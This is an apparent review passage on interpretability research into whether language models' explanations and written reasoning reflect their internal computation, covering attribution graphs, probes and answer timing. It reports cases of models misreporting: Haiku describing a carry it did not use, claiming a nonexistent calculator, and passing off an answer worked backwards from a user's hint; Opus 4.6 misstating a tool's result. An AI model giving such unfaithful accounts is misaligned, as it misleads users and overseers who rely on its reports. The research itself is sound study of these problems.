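$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $a^\ell$ contains the features' activations, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ approximates the real block's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training pushes $\hat{y}^\ell$ towards the real output while penalising active features. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token.

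A model that runs on these substitutes is called a replacement model, and it only roughly copies the original. In tests on a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of the prompts. The researchers therefore build a corrected copy for each prompt they study. They fix the attention patterns at their values from the original model's run and add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. The corrected copy's output exactly matches the original's on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the computation in the error nodes.

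With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Drawing every contribution as an arrow gives an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the nodes that matter least. This typically cuts their number tenfold and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. The researchers then group related features by hand, so that several features about Texas become a single box.

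The graph describes the copy, which might reach the same answer in a different way from the original model. To check, the researchers set a group of features in the original model to a negative multiple of its normal activation, or switch on a group from another prompt. They then see whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates features for naming a capital. The two groups together activate features for saying "Austin".

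Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged, and Haiku completed the prompt with something that wasn't a capital.

To replace the state, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Replacements that weren't US states sometimes needed a stronger edit, possibly because they fit less naturally into a question about a state.

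If Haiku explained its answer by saying that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, this experiment would support both steps and their order, much as the later lens swaps do for newer Claude models. The explanation would still be incomplete, because Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku also used a shortcut alongside the two steps. The edit shows only that the two-step route could override the shortcut.

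### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku also answers "36+59=" correctly, but the graph doesn't show the addition method taught in school. One route estimates the total. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. Another route handles only the last digits, and its feature for "6 plus 9" activates one for sums ending in 5. The answer is 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

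The "6 plus 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs this intermediate step, which recognises particular pairs, because a single feature cannot detect a given sum directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. To detect every sum equal to 5, it would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four inputs, paired differently. If the input totals for the first two pairs both pass the threshold, at least one of the other two must pass it as well, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

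Ameisen and colleagues tested the two routes by suppressing features in each. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit route became inactive, while the "near 92" features stayed mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though the same logic predicts 92, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing the rough-size features disabled the estimate but left the last digit intact.

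The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that contains no written sum. In one citation, Haiku had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", Haiku predicted 1998 instead.

They then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. Nothing in the graph corresponds to a carry. They had also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as for the sum on its own.

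The edited answer of 98 does not settle this point, because column addition would also give 98 with 9 + 9 in the last place, where 18 carries a 1 just as 15 does. The estimate near 92 is better evidence because it remained when the last-digit route was suppressed, whereas in column addition the tens digit depends on the carry. A sharper test would replace "6 plus 9" with "6 plus 0". Column addition would then give 86, while an estimate near 92 combined with a final 6 should favour 96.

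### Addition in open models

Two studies of open models reached apparently opposite conclusions about how models add. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined individual neurons in Llama 3, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Many of these neurons followed a simple rule. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range.

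The researchers could assign 91 percent of the important neurons to rules of this kind, though they had defined the rules themselves. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from rules that didn't apply. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers.

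Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that there is an algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent a number $a$ approximately as

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

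The matrix $C$ places these nine values in the residual stream. Each cosine and sine pair works like the hand of a dial that returns to its starting point after $T$ steps. On the ten-step dial, the hand points to 6 for the number 36, and another 59 steps move it to 5, the last digit of 95. The 100-step dial and the value of $a$ itself carry information about size.

The researchers call this the "Clock" algorithm. In GPT-J, attention moves the two numbers to the final position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. To test the representation, they used activation patching but inserted the nine-value approximation instead of the real activation. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled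 order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit anything.

Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, so the disagreement can't come from the choice of models. It seems to be mostly about the level of description. Ameisen and colleagues consider the trigonometric account complementary to their own, with the ten-step dial corresponding to the last-digit route. However, some of Haiku's features, such as those for numbers that start with 9, don't fit on any dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the feed-forward blocks combine two helices into one, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods.

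In all three accounts, the models work out rough size and remainders in parallel, and no account includes a carry. This may depend on how a model reads numbers. The open models read each of these numbers as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads one digit at a time might add differently, and column addition would be a more natural method for it.

### Was "I carried the 1" a false report?

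The steps in Haiku's explanation are correct arithmetic and lead to 95. People often ask "how did you get that?" because they want a solution they can check, and a teacher who knew the answer by heart might reply with the column method. On this reading, the explanation is a way to work out the sum, not a claim about what happened inside Haiku.

However, the user asked how Haiku got the answer, and Haiku replied in the first person and the past tense. As an answer to that question, the reply is mostly false. Haiku did use the 6 and the 9 to find the final 5, but nothing in the graph corresponds to the carry or the separate addition of the tens.

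Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to do sums through a separate process that produced the parallel routes, and nothing required the two to agree. If that is right, Haiku would probably have described a carry however it had computed the sum.

If Haiku's explanation is a report of its computation rather than a textbook solution, it should change when the computation changes. Researchers could test this by blocking one of Haiku's routes to the answer and asking again. Lindsey and colleagues did not try this, and a single conversation can't settle the matter, though larger studies have since compared models' explanations with their internals across many questions.

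"False report" still seems a fairer description of the reply than "lie". A user who believed the reply would be wrong about how the model adds, but there is no evidence that Haiku could have described the routes it actually used. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, although the method it describes is a correct way to add.

### Three written calculations

A written chain of thought can also misdescribe a step that the model does use. Lindsey and colleagues traced one step in each of three calculations that Haiku wrote out before answering.

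The first problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph shows that Haiku found the square root of 64 and used the result, 8, to write 0.8, so its stated reasoning matched its computation.

The second required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't work out directly. It said it had used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph and concluded that Haiku was guessing. They couldn't rule out a computation that their method missed, such as a bias towards values near 1 and −1, where the cosines of random numbers most often fall.

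The third used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The problem required Haiku to compute the cosine and then multiply it by 5. The graph shows that Haiku instead worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and then presented 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for the hinted 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the stated cosine away from 0.8.

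The researchers also varied the hint. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning ended at whatever answer the user suggested. When they added hints to the square-root problem, Haiku sometimes second-guessed itself but always reached the correct result. This comparison would have revealed the hint's influence without access to the model's internals. The graph also shows that the hint took effect through a division Haiku never mentioned.

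Haiku could still have used the 0.8 in the third calculation to reach its answer, since it needed a number to multiply by 5. If so, the 0.8 meets the first condition set out by Barez and colleagues, that a step should be causally relevant. But it fails their second condition, because the conclusion depended on a hint that the reasoning presented as an independent result.

### What the first graphs could not show

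Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes. The cases show that each kind of match and mismatch can occur in Haiku, but not how often its accounts are faithful. The researchers also had a clear idea of what they would find before they traced the hinted calculation, which someone auditing an unfamiliar answer wouldn't have.

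Researchers still have to interpret the features in a successful graph. Working from examples of ordinary text, Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that detected sums ending in 5. They noticed the mistake because they could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. There is no such complete list of examples for concepts like a harmful request or a legal argument.

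The edits used to test a graph are also coarse. The researchers usually changed several features at once, tried different ranges of layers, and kept the range with the largest effect. The same edits had similar effects in the corrected copy and the original model one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer.

The most serious gap was attention. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. When asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answered "B". The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct. For the same reason, the researchers couldn't explain why Haiku had used the hint in the cosine problem.

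### Tracing attention

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. An attention block contains many attention heads, each of which gives every earlier position a score for how strongly to draw on it. Before normalisation, the score depends on the activation $x_q$ at the current position and the activation $x_k$ at the earlier one. If each activation is a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

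$$x_q^{\top} W x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \left(u_i^{\top} W v_j\right)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ measure how active each feature is at the two positions, $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions, and $W$ belongs to the attention head. The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention. The researchers also recorded how much each head contributed to each arrow in the graph.

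For the question about the war, the researchers found "correct answer" features at the option 1945. These features caused attention heads to attend to that option and carry its letter, B, to the answer. The researchers confirmed this role by steering the features to mark a different option as correct.

Haiku said yes when asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, but Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that it had first computed the sum. Instead, a feature for numbers five apart was active at the 23 and matched the 5 in the question. Some attention heads respond to such matches and others to mismatches, and the same heads helped Haiku judge whether bananas are yellow. If Haiku had said that it reached its answer by adding 18 and 5 and comparing the result with 23, it would have described a process for which the researchers found little evidence.

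The new method shows why an attention head gives a position a high score, but doesn't automatically show why competing positions scored lower. Error nodes still hid much of how the "correct answer" features arose. The published examples don't revisit the cosine problem, so they don't show why Haiku followed the hint.

### Two answers competing in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has since used attribution graphs to study unexpected behaviour in a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a geometry problem from its training, in which the area of a triangle was 24. The model repeatedly derived 24 and then wrote 48. It complained that it kept writing 48 by accident, and joked that a demon had possessed it. In its final solution, it correctly derived 24, then gave the area as 48 on the next line.

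The training data contained a wrong answer key that rewarded the model for answering 48. An attribution graph traced the final "48" to a feature for saying 48 that was already active while the model read the problem. A second tool, a copy of the model trained to put activations into words, described the problem at that point as a classic with a standard answer of 48. This suggests that the model had memorised 48 and that its written derivation didn't determine its answer. Anthropic doesn't report suppressing the "say 48" feature to see whether the model would then answer 24, which would have been the direct test.

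In this case, a reader could see from the text that something was wrong, but a second case in the same document was harder to spot. Opus 4.6 called a software tool to solve a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The tool returned 492, but the model told the user that it had returned 491.

The investigators saw active features related to deception and wondered whether the model was misleading the user on purpose, but the graph pointed to a simpler cause. Opus 4.6 had already worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it reported the result, it attended more to that earlier answer than to the tool's output. The deception features were active on the tokens after "491", which suggests that the model detected the discrepancy only after writing the number.

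## When answers form during written reasoning

If models often have their answers as early as Claude Opus 4.6 had the answer 491, much of the reasoning they write can't be how they found those answers. To measure how often this happens, researchers track a value through a model's whole response and compare when it becomes decodable from the activations with when it appears in the text.

### How to date an answer

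In the most controlled version of this experiment, every problem has the same layout, so a given token position always plays the same role. The researcher trains a separate probe for each variable $v$, layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, then tests it on new problems. She dates the value to the first position where the best layer's probe beats a chosen threshold $\tau$:

$$t^*(v) = \min\{\,t : \max_\ell\, \mathrm{acc}(t,\ell,v) > \tau\,\}$$

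Positions are numbered from the start of the chain of thought, so a negative $t^*$ means the value was decodable before the model wrote any reasoning. If $t^*$ falls just before the written value, the model probably computed the value while writing its reasoning.

Ordinary reasoning doesn't line up token by token, so researchers use one of two other methods. They train a probe that pools the activations of everything written so far, or they use forced answering, which cuts the chain off after each step and makes the model answer immediately. Forced answering shows what the model can produce from that point, including anything it computes after the cut.

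### Sub-answers in arithmetic

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) ran the controlled version on nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to restate both equations, write "B = 5", substitute to get "A = 1 + 5", and finish with "A = 6". The researchers trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000. No sum appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that 2 + 3 makes 5.

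The researchers set the threshold at 90 percent. Before the written reasoning began, the best probe on Qwen 2.5 7B recovered B in 50.5 percent of problems and A in 17.9 percent. Probe accuracy passed the threshold for B only in the equation "B = 5", and for A only in "A = 6". The other eight models showed the same pattern. When the researchers added an equation for a variable that the answer didn't need, no probe on Qwen recovered that variable in more than 44 percent of problems.

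Activation patching supported this timing. Kudo and colleagues took activations from a second problem and inserted them one equation and four layers at a time. Patches in the written chain could change Qwen's final answer to the second problem's answer, while patches in the question had little effect. When Qwen was about to write the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", patching "B = 5" changed that digit, but patching the earlier "B = 2 + 3" didn't. Qwen was apparently reading B from its own text instead of adding 2 and 3 again.

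Kudo and colleagues conclude from this that the chains are faithful. The evidence is good for these problems, but the prompt dictated every step. The experiment therefore shows that models can compute through steps they are told to write, and is weaker evidence about steps they choose themselves. Qwen also didn't strictly need the chain, since it solved 77.8 percent of the problems when it had to give the answer directly. Even then, the probes recovered A in only 40.8 percent of problems before the answer line began, so the model seems to put off a calculation until it needs the result, with or without written steps.

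Sometimes the model wrote a wrong value even though its activations contained the correct one. In one problem where B was 4, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B returned 4 before the model wrote 0. Kudo and colleagues often saw this in wrong answers, though they don't know what causes it.

Carries are harder to identify. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for them in Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of its later training. Probes recovered the carries about equally well in the first and last copies, even at the end of the question. But when Dalton patched activations between the two problems in each of 64 pairs with opposite carries, the model never gave the sum that the new carry implied. A method that searches for the right part of the activation to swap succeeded in at most 12.5 percent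 of pairs.

The written carries affected Olmo's later predictions, which shifted when Dalton stopped later tokens from attending to a step that applied a carry. The shift was larger in the two later copies than in the first. The probe readings don't show that Olmo had computed the carries before it began writing, because a linear probe can derive many of them from stored digits.

### Answers before any reasoning

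Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the final answer at a single position, the colon after "Let's think step by step", just before the model starts reasoning. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four yes/no tasks: spotting anachronisms, judging whether a statement about sports was plausible, judging whether an action was socially acceptable, and deciding whether a conclusion followed from some premises.

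Their probe is very simple. They average the activations at the colon over training examples that the model went on to answer "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

They then score each new example by how closely its activation points in the direction $w$. The AUC of these scores is the chance that a random "yes" example scores higher than a random "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It exceeded 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Logical deduction was the exception, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.88.

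The researchers tested whether this direction could control the answer by adding a multiple of $w$ to the activation at every token the model wrote. This changed answers more often than adding a vector of the same size in a random perpendicular direction, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models. In one example, the model had correctly called it implausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw. With the vector added, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and called the sentence plausible.

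A language model classified the reasoning behind a sample of 200 changed answers. In 47 cases, a false premise supported the new answer, as with Messi. In 40, the premises were true but the new answer didn't follow from them. In another 108, the premises were false and the new answer didn't follow from them either, so steering often just damaged the reasoning.

Cox and colleagues argue that the 40 cases with true premises show that the answer didn't depend on the written reasoning. But they also steered the tokens where the model stated its answer, which could have changed the answer directly, as they acknowledge. The steering shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that an unsteered model has settled on an answer by the colon.

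The probing result itself is less controversial. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established and cites similar work in which researchers decoded a model's decision to call a software tool before the model wrote anything.

### Both patterns in reasoning models

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests general knowledge, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level science.

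Three methods predicted the model's final answer at each point in a chain of reasoning: a pooling probe, a forced answer, and a second language model that read only the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, well before the second model could predict the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

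The researchers measure the mismatch by comparing how fast the methods improve as the chain goes on. A value near 0 means the methods improve at the same rate.

| | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe against text reader | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer against text reader | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, probe against text reader | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, forced answer against text reader | 0.334 | 0.185 |

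A chain is called "performative" if it continues after the model has become confident but doesn't reveal that confidence. For example, when asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90 percent from the first step and stayed there. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux chains, the probe's confidence started at 90 percent or more and did not fall below that level.

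Expressions of doubt did carry some information, though, since backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations appeared about half as often per step in those 215 chains as in the rest. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when a model wrote such a remark and when the probe's reading shifted.

The label "performative" is also stronger than the measurement supports. The researchers told the text reader to return no answer if the text didn't yet support one, so the gap partly reflects how late the conclusion appears in the written reasoning. Someone who discusses every option before naming the right one would produce the same gap without being deceptive.

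### Does the type of task explain the difference?

Kudo and colleagues think so, pointing out that a model can answer questions about sports from memory, while their own problems require calculation. In the study by Cox and colleagues, the probes were weakest on logical deduction, the task most like arithmetic. The fuller results in this table fit that explanation less clearly. The accuracies are averages over the five models, and the other two columns give the range across models.

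| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Answers that changed when dots replaced the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social judgement | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% |
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% |
| Sports | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% |

The probes did much better on sports than on logical deduction, although written reasoning raised accuracy by over nine points on both. This suggests that early answers aren't limited to tasks where models don't need to reason. Within logical deduction, the model that benefited from reasoning even had the better probe: Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points and had the strongest probe, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the weakest.

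On logical deduction, three of the five models almost never changed a correct answer when dots replaced their reasoning (last column), even though the probes had predicted that answer poorly at the colon. Those models probably computed the answer after the colon without needing the written reasoning. Poor probe accuracy before the reasoning therefore doesn't show that a model needs to write it out.

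Results also vary between models. On the same GPQA-Diamond questions, the mismatch was 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS 120B. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of a reasoning chain and recorded the model's confidence. In GPT-OSS 20B, most of the rise in confidence usually came at one sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. The jump there was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. Across four sets of maths, logic and science problems, the boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the chain in Gemma 4 26B and after 43 to 68 percent in GPT-OSS 20B. They conclude that model family affects its position more than problem difficulty does.

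This conflicts with *Reasoning Theater* less than it seems to, because Scalena and colleagues left out every problem that a model could solve without reasoning. Those are the problems where a model is most likely to have an answer from the start. A percentage also depends on how much a model writes after settling on an answer, so Gemma's boundary may come early partly because Gemma writes more after that point.

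Task type explains some of the difference in when answers form. Models tend to have an answer early when they can recall it and late when they have to calculate it. On harder problems, models given the same questions vary a lot in how soon they settle on an answer and how much they write afterwards.

### The final answer or just the next word?

A more basic objection to using probes to determine when an answer forms is that a probe may recover an option because the model is about to mention it, whether or not it will be the answer. A model that weighs several options writes their names, and its activations just before each name must contain the information needed to produce it.

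Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two. They used artificial puzzles in which the model discusses several candidates, and took the activation just before it first named a wrong one, at a point where it hadn't yet named the right one. From the same activations they trained one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned, $M$, and another to predict the final answer, $F$. With $K$ candidates, they compare how far each probe beats chance:

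$$\Delta = \left[\mathrm{acc}(M) - \tfrac{1}{K-1}\right] - \left[\mathrm{acc}(F) - \tfrac{1}{K}\right]$$

The chance level for $M$ is higher because the next candidate at these positions is never the right one.

In Qwen 3.5 4B, the probes recovered the next mention 96.6 percent of the time (chance was 23.4 percent) and the final answer 22.1 percent of the time (chance was 18.6 percent). After subtracting chance, the gap between the two was about 70 percentage points. In Llama 3.1 8B it was 58 points. The final answer became readable only when it was about to appear in the conclusion. Accuracy was 18 percent sixteen tokens before the answer, 39 percent four tokens before and 86 percent one token before, then fell to 39 percent two tokens after it.

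The researchers tested whether their probe was too weak to find a final answer. They added the correct candidate's vector to the activations at a tenth of full strength, and accuracy rose to 31.7 percent. The model could still have stored its answer in some other form, which this check wouldn't cover.

Han and colleagues also swapped whole activations between two such positions in the same chain. The next mention changed to the other candidate in 70 percent of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5 percent. The test was exploratory, and they don't treat it as proof that the final answer is independent of those activations.

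Their follow-up had the opposite result. They gave MMLU questions to Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, and used a pooling probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The probe beat its baseline by 23 percentage points when predicting the next letter the model would mention and by 63 points when predicting its final answer. Before the model had mentioned any letter, the probe could already predict the final answer at 40 points above baseline. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80 percent of the time and the correct one 12 percent, so it was tracking what the model would say rather than what was true.

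Han and colleagues can't say what reversed the result, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed at once. An attempt to vary them separately failed when some of the probes didn't train properly.

The objection most weakens claims that use a probe at one point inside a chain to date a decision, especially where the model is comparing named options. It weakens the main measurement in *Reasoning Theater* less, because the follow-up found a real signal for the final answer on the same kind of question, but it does undermine the inference from "the answer is readable" to "the model has decided". The same is true of Cox and colleagues' result. Their probe reads the colon, where the next words begin an argument rather than give the answer, so it is unlikely to succeed just by detecting an imminent word.

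In the arithmetic study, the sub-answer is the same digit as the next word, so when the probe finds 5 just before "B = 5", it could be detecting a stored result or preparation to write the digit. This ambiguity doesn't undermine the claim that B formed late, and the patching results don't depend on the probe. The commitment boundary is also based on forced answers, so the ambiguity doesn't affect where it falls.

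Interventions can show that an answer signal affects the model's answer, but not when the model settled on that answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that removing the direction for the answer's token changed whether a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly in up to 55 percent of cases on one set of puzzles. However, a signal that only represented a word the model was about to write would also affect the answer.

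### Later steps and their influence

If a model settles on an answer partway through a chain of reasoning, the steps after that point, the commitment boundary, should matter less. Scalena and colleagues tested this by altering numbers in the chains that GPT-OSS 20B wrote for hard competition problems. When they altered 20 percent of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95 percent of runs, compared with 61 percent when they altered the same share before it. With half of the numbers altered, the figures were 72 percent after the boundary and 27 percent before it.

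The paper describes the later steps as having little or no influence, but a change in 28 percent of answers is not negligible. The comparison also favours the paper's conclusion, because the runs with early errors cut off the rest of the chain, leaving the model no chance to recover, while the runs with late errors kept the early steps intact.

The altered numbers may also have included the answer itself, which the end of a chain often repeats. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that when a finished chain contains an explicit answer, models tend to copy it instead of following the steps again. The experimenters also stopped models after each step during generation and asked for the answer, which wasn't available early and built up gradually. So steps that a model needed while writing can look irrelevant to someone who edits the finished text.

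Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured influence step by step in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and measured the model's margin, meaning how far the score of the correct answer exceeds that of the best wrong one:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{margin}_{\text{clean}} - \text{margin}_{\text{corrupted}}}{|\text{margin}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

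If the error reduces the margin from 8 to 2, the influence is 75. A negative value means the error made the model more confident in the correct answer.

The researchers report a "reasoning horizon", the step with the most influence, at 70 to 85 percent of the way through the chain, after which steps contribute little. Their detailed results are more mixed:

| Task | Steps in chain | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
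|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 8 | step 6 | step 5 | step 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | step 11 | step 11 | step 9 |
| Chains of logical rules | 16 | step 16 | step 16 | step 11 |

For Llama and DeepSeek on the logic task, influence peaked at the last step, so no decline followed. Where influence did fall, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the design of the test could also explain the drop. An error in a late step leaves the earlier steps in place, and those may be enough to reach the answer. The late step would then be redundant in this test even if the model had used it.

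Gemma's results on the logic task are harder to explain away. It answered 99 percent of the questions correctly, but its average influence was −52.5, so damaging the chain generally increased its margin. It is therefore very unlikely that its written steps produced those answers. On the bracket task, probes on Gemma recovered the depth of the brackets 82 percent of the time while the model got every answer wrong, another case where a variable could be decoded but didn't help the model answer correctly.

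### A guess that the text then checks

A model's written reasoning can still be genuine if the model formed its answer early. People often guess a solution and then check it, and the check is real if a bad result would have changed their minds. So the useful test is whether the written reasoning could have changed the early answer.

Cox and colleagues' results on anachronisms show that written reasoning can sometimes change an answer the model could have given without it. Probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before the chain of thought, and replacing the chain with dots changed at most 14 percent of correct answers. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, 52 to 78 percent changed. On sports questions, the probe for Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.956 before reasoning, yet 52 percent of the model's correct answers changed when dots replaced the chain.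 The probe may often be detecting a leaning that the chain then confirms.

Ordinary chains contain such reversals too. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, it first leaned towards an answer that fits Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 percent. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a different answer. Scalena and colleagues found many chains in which GPT-OSS 20B was confident in one answer and later replaced it. These chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

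Even the "New World Order" chain could be a check that passed, since a check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged. The remark about needing to recall the term is harder to defend if the answer was already available. A chain can also misstate the order of events even when every line matters, for example by presenting a check as the original derivation. Haiku's cosine calculation is worse because it was worked backwards from a hint and couldn't have shown that the hint was wrong.

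### Signs of error that the text doesn't show

Checking only helps if something in the model responds when the reasoning goes wrong. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to predict whether a chain of thought would end in a wrong answer. Predicting whether an answer will be wrong is different from predicting the answer itself. As *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out, a model can settle firmly on a wrong answer, so a probe for correctness doesn't show when the model settled on its answer.

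On 200 competition-style maths problems, a probe at the end of the chain of thought separated Qwen 2.5 3B's right and wrong solutions with an AUC of 0.95. When the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence out of 5, its ratings averaged 4.87 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. The ratings carried some information, with an AUC of 0.67, but a reader would hardly notice the difference between those averages.

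The signal was also present by the first step. In a separate sample of 89 problems, a probe on that step alone scored 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the whole chain. A classifier given only the words of that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors and conceals them.

A simpler reading is that the first step reveals how hard the problem is for the model. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Wrong solutions got higher error scores in four models, though only 13 to 24 problems per model had solutions of both kinds. The same comparison found no clear difference in a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The text classifier counted only words and phrases, so its failure doesn't rule out clues in the text. The model may also be unable to report a signal that predicts its failure, although "conceal"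 implies that it can.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to correct the reasoning. Pushing activations away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. For Qwen 2.5 3B, using the probe to choose among 12 solutions gave 62 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for taking the most common answer.

Their most direct test patched activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. Full replacement cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65 to 35 percent and left the 7B model's at 33 percent. Blending the two activations equally made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to 0 percent for the 3B model and 7 percent for the 7B model. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

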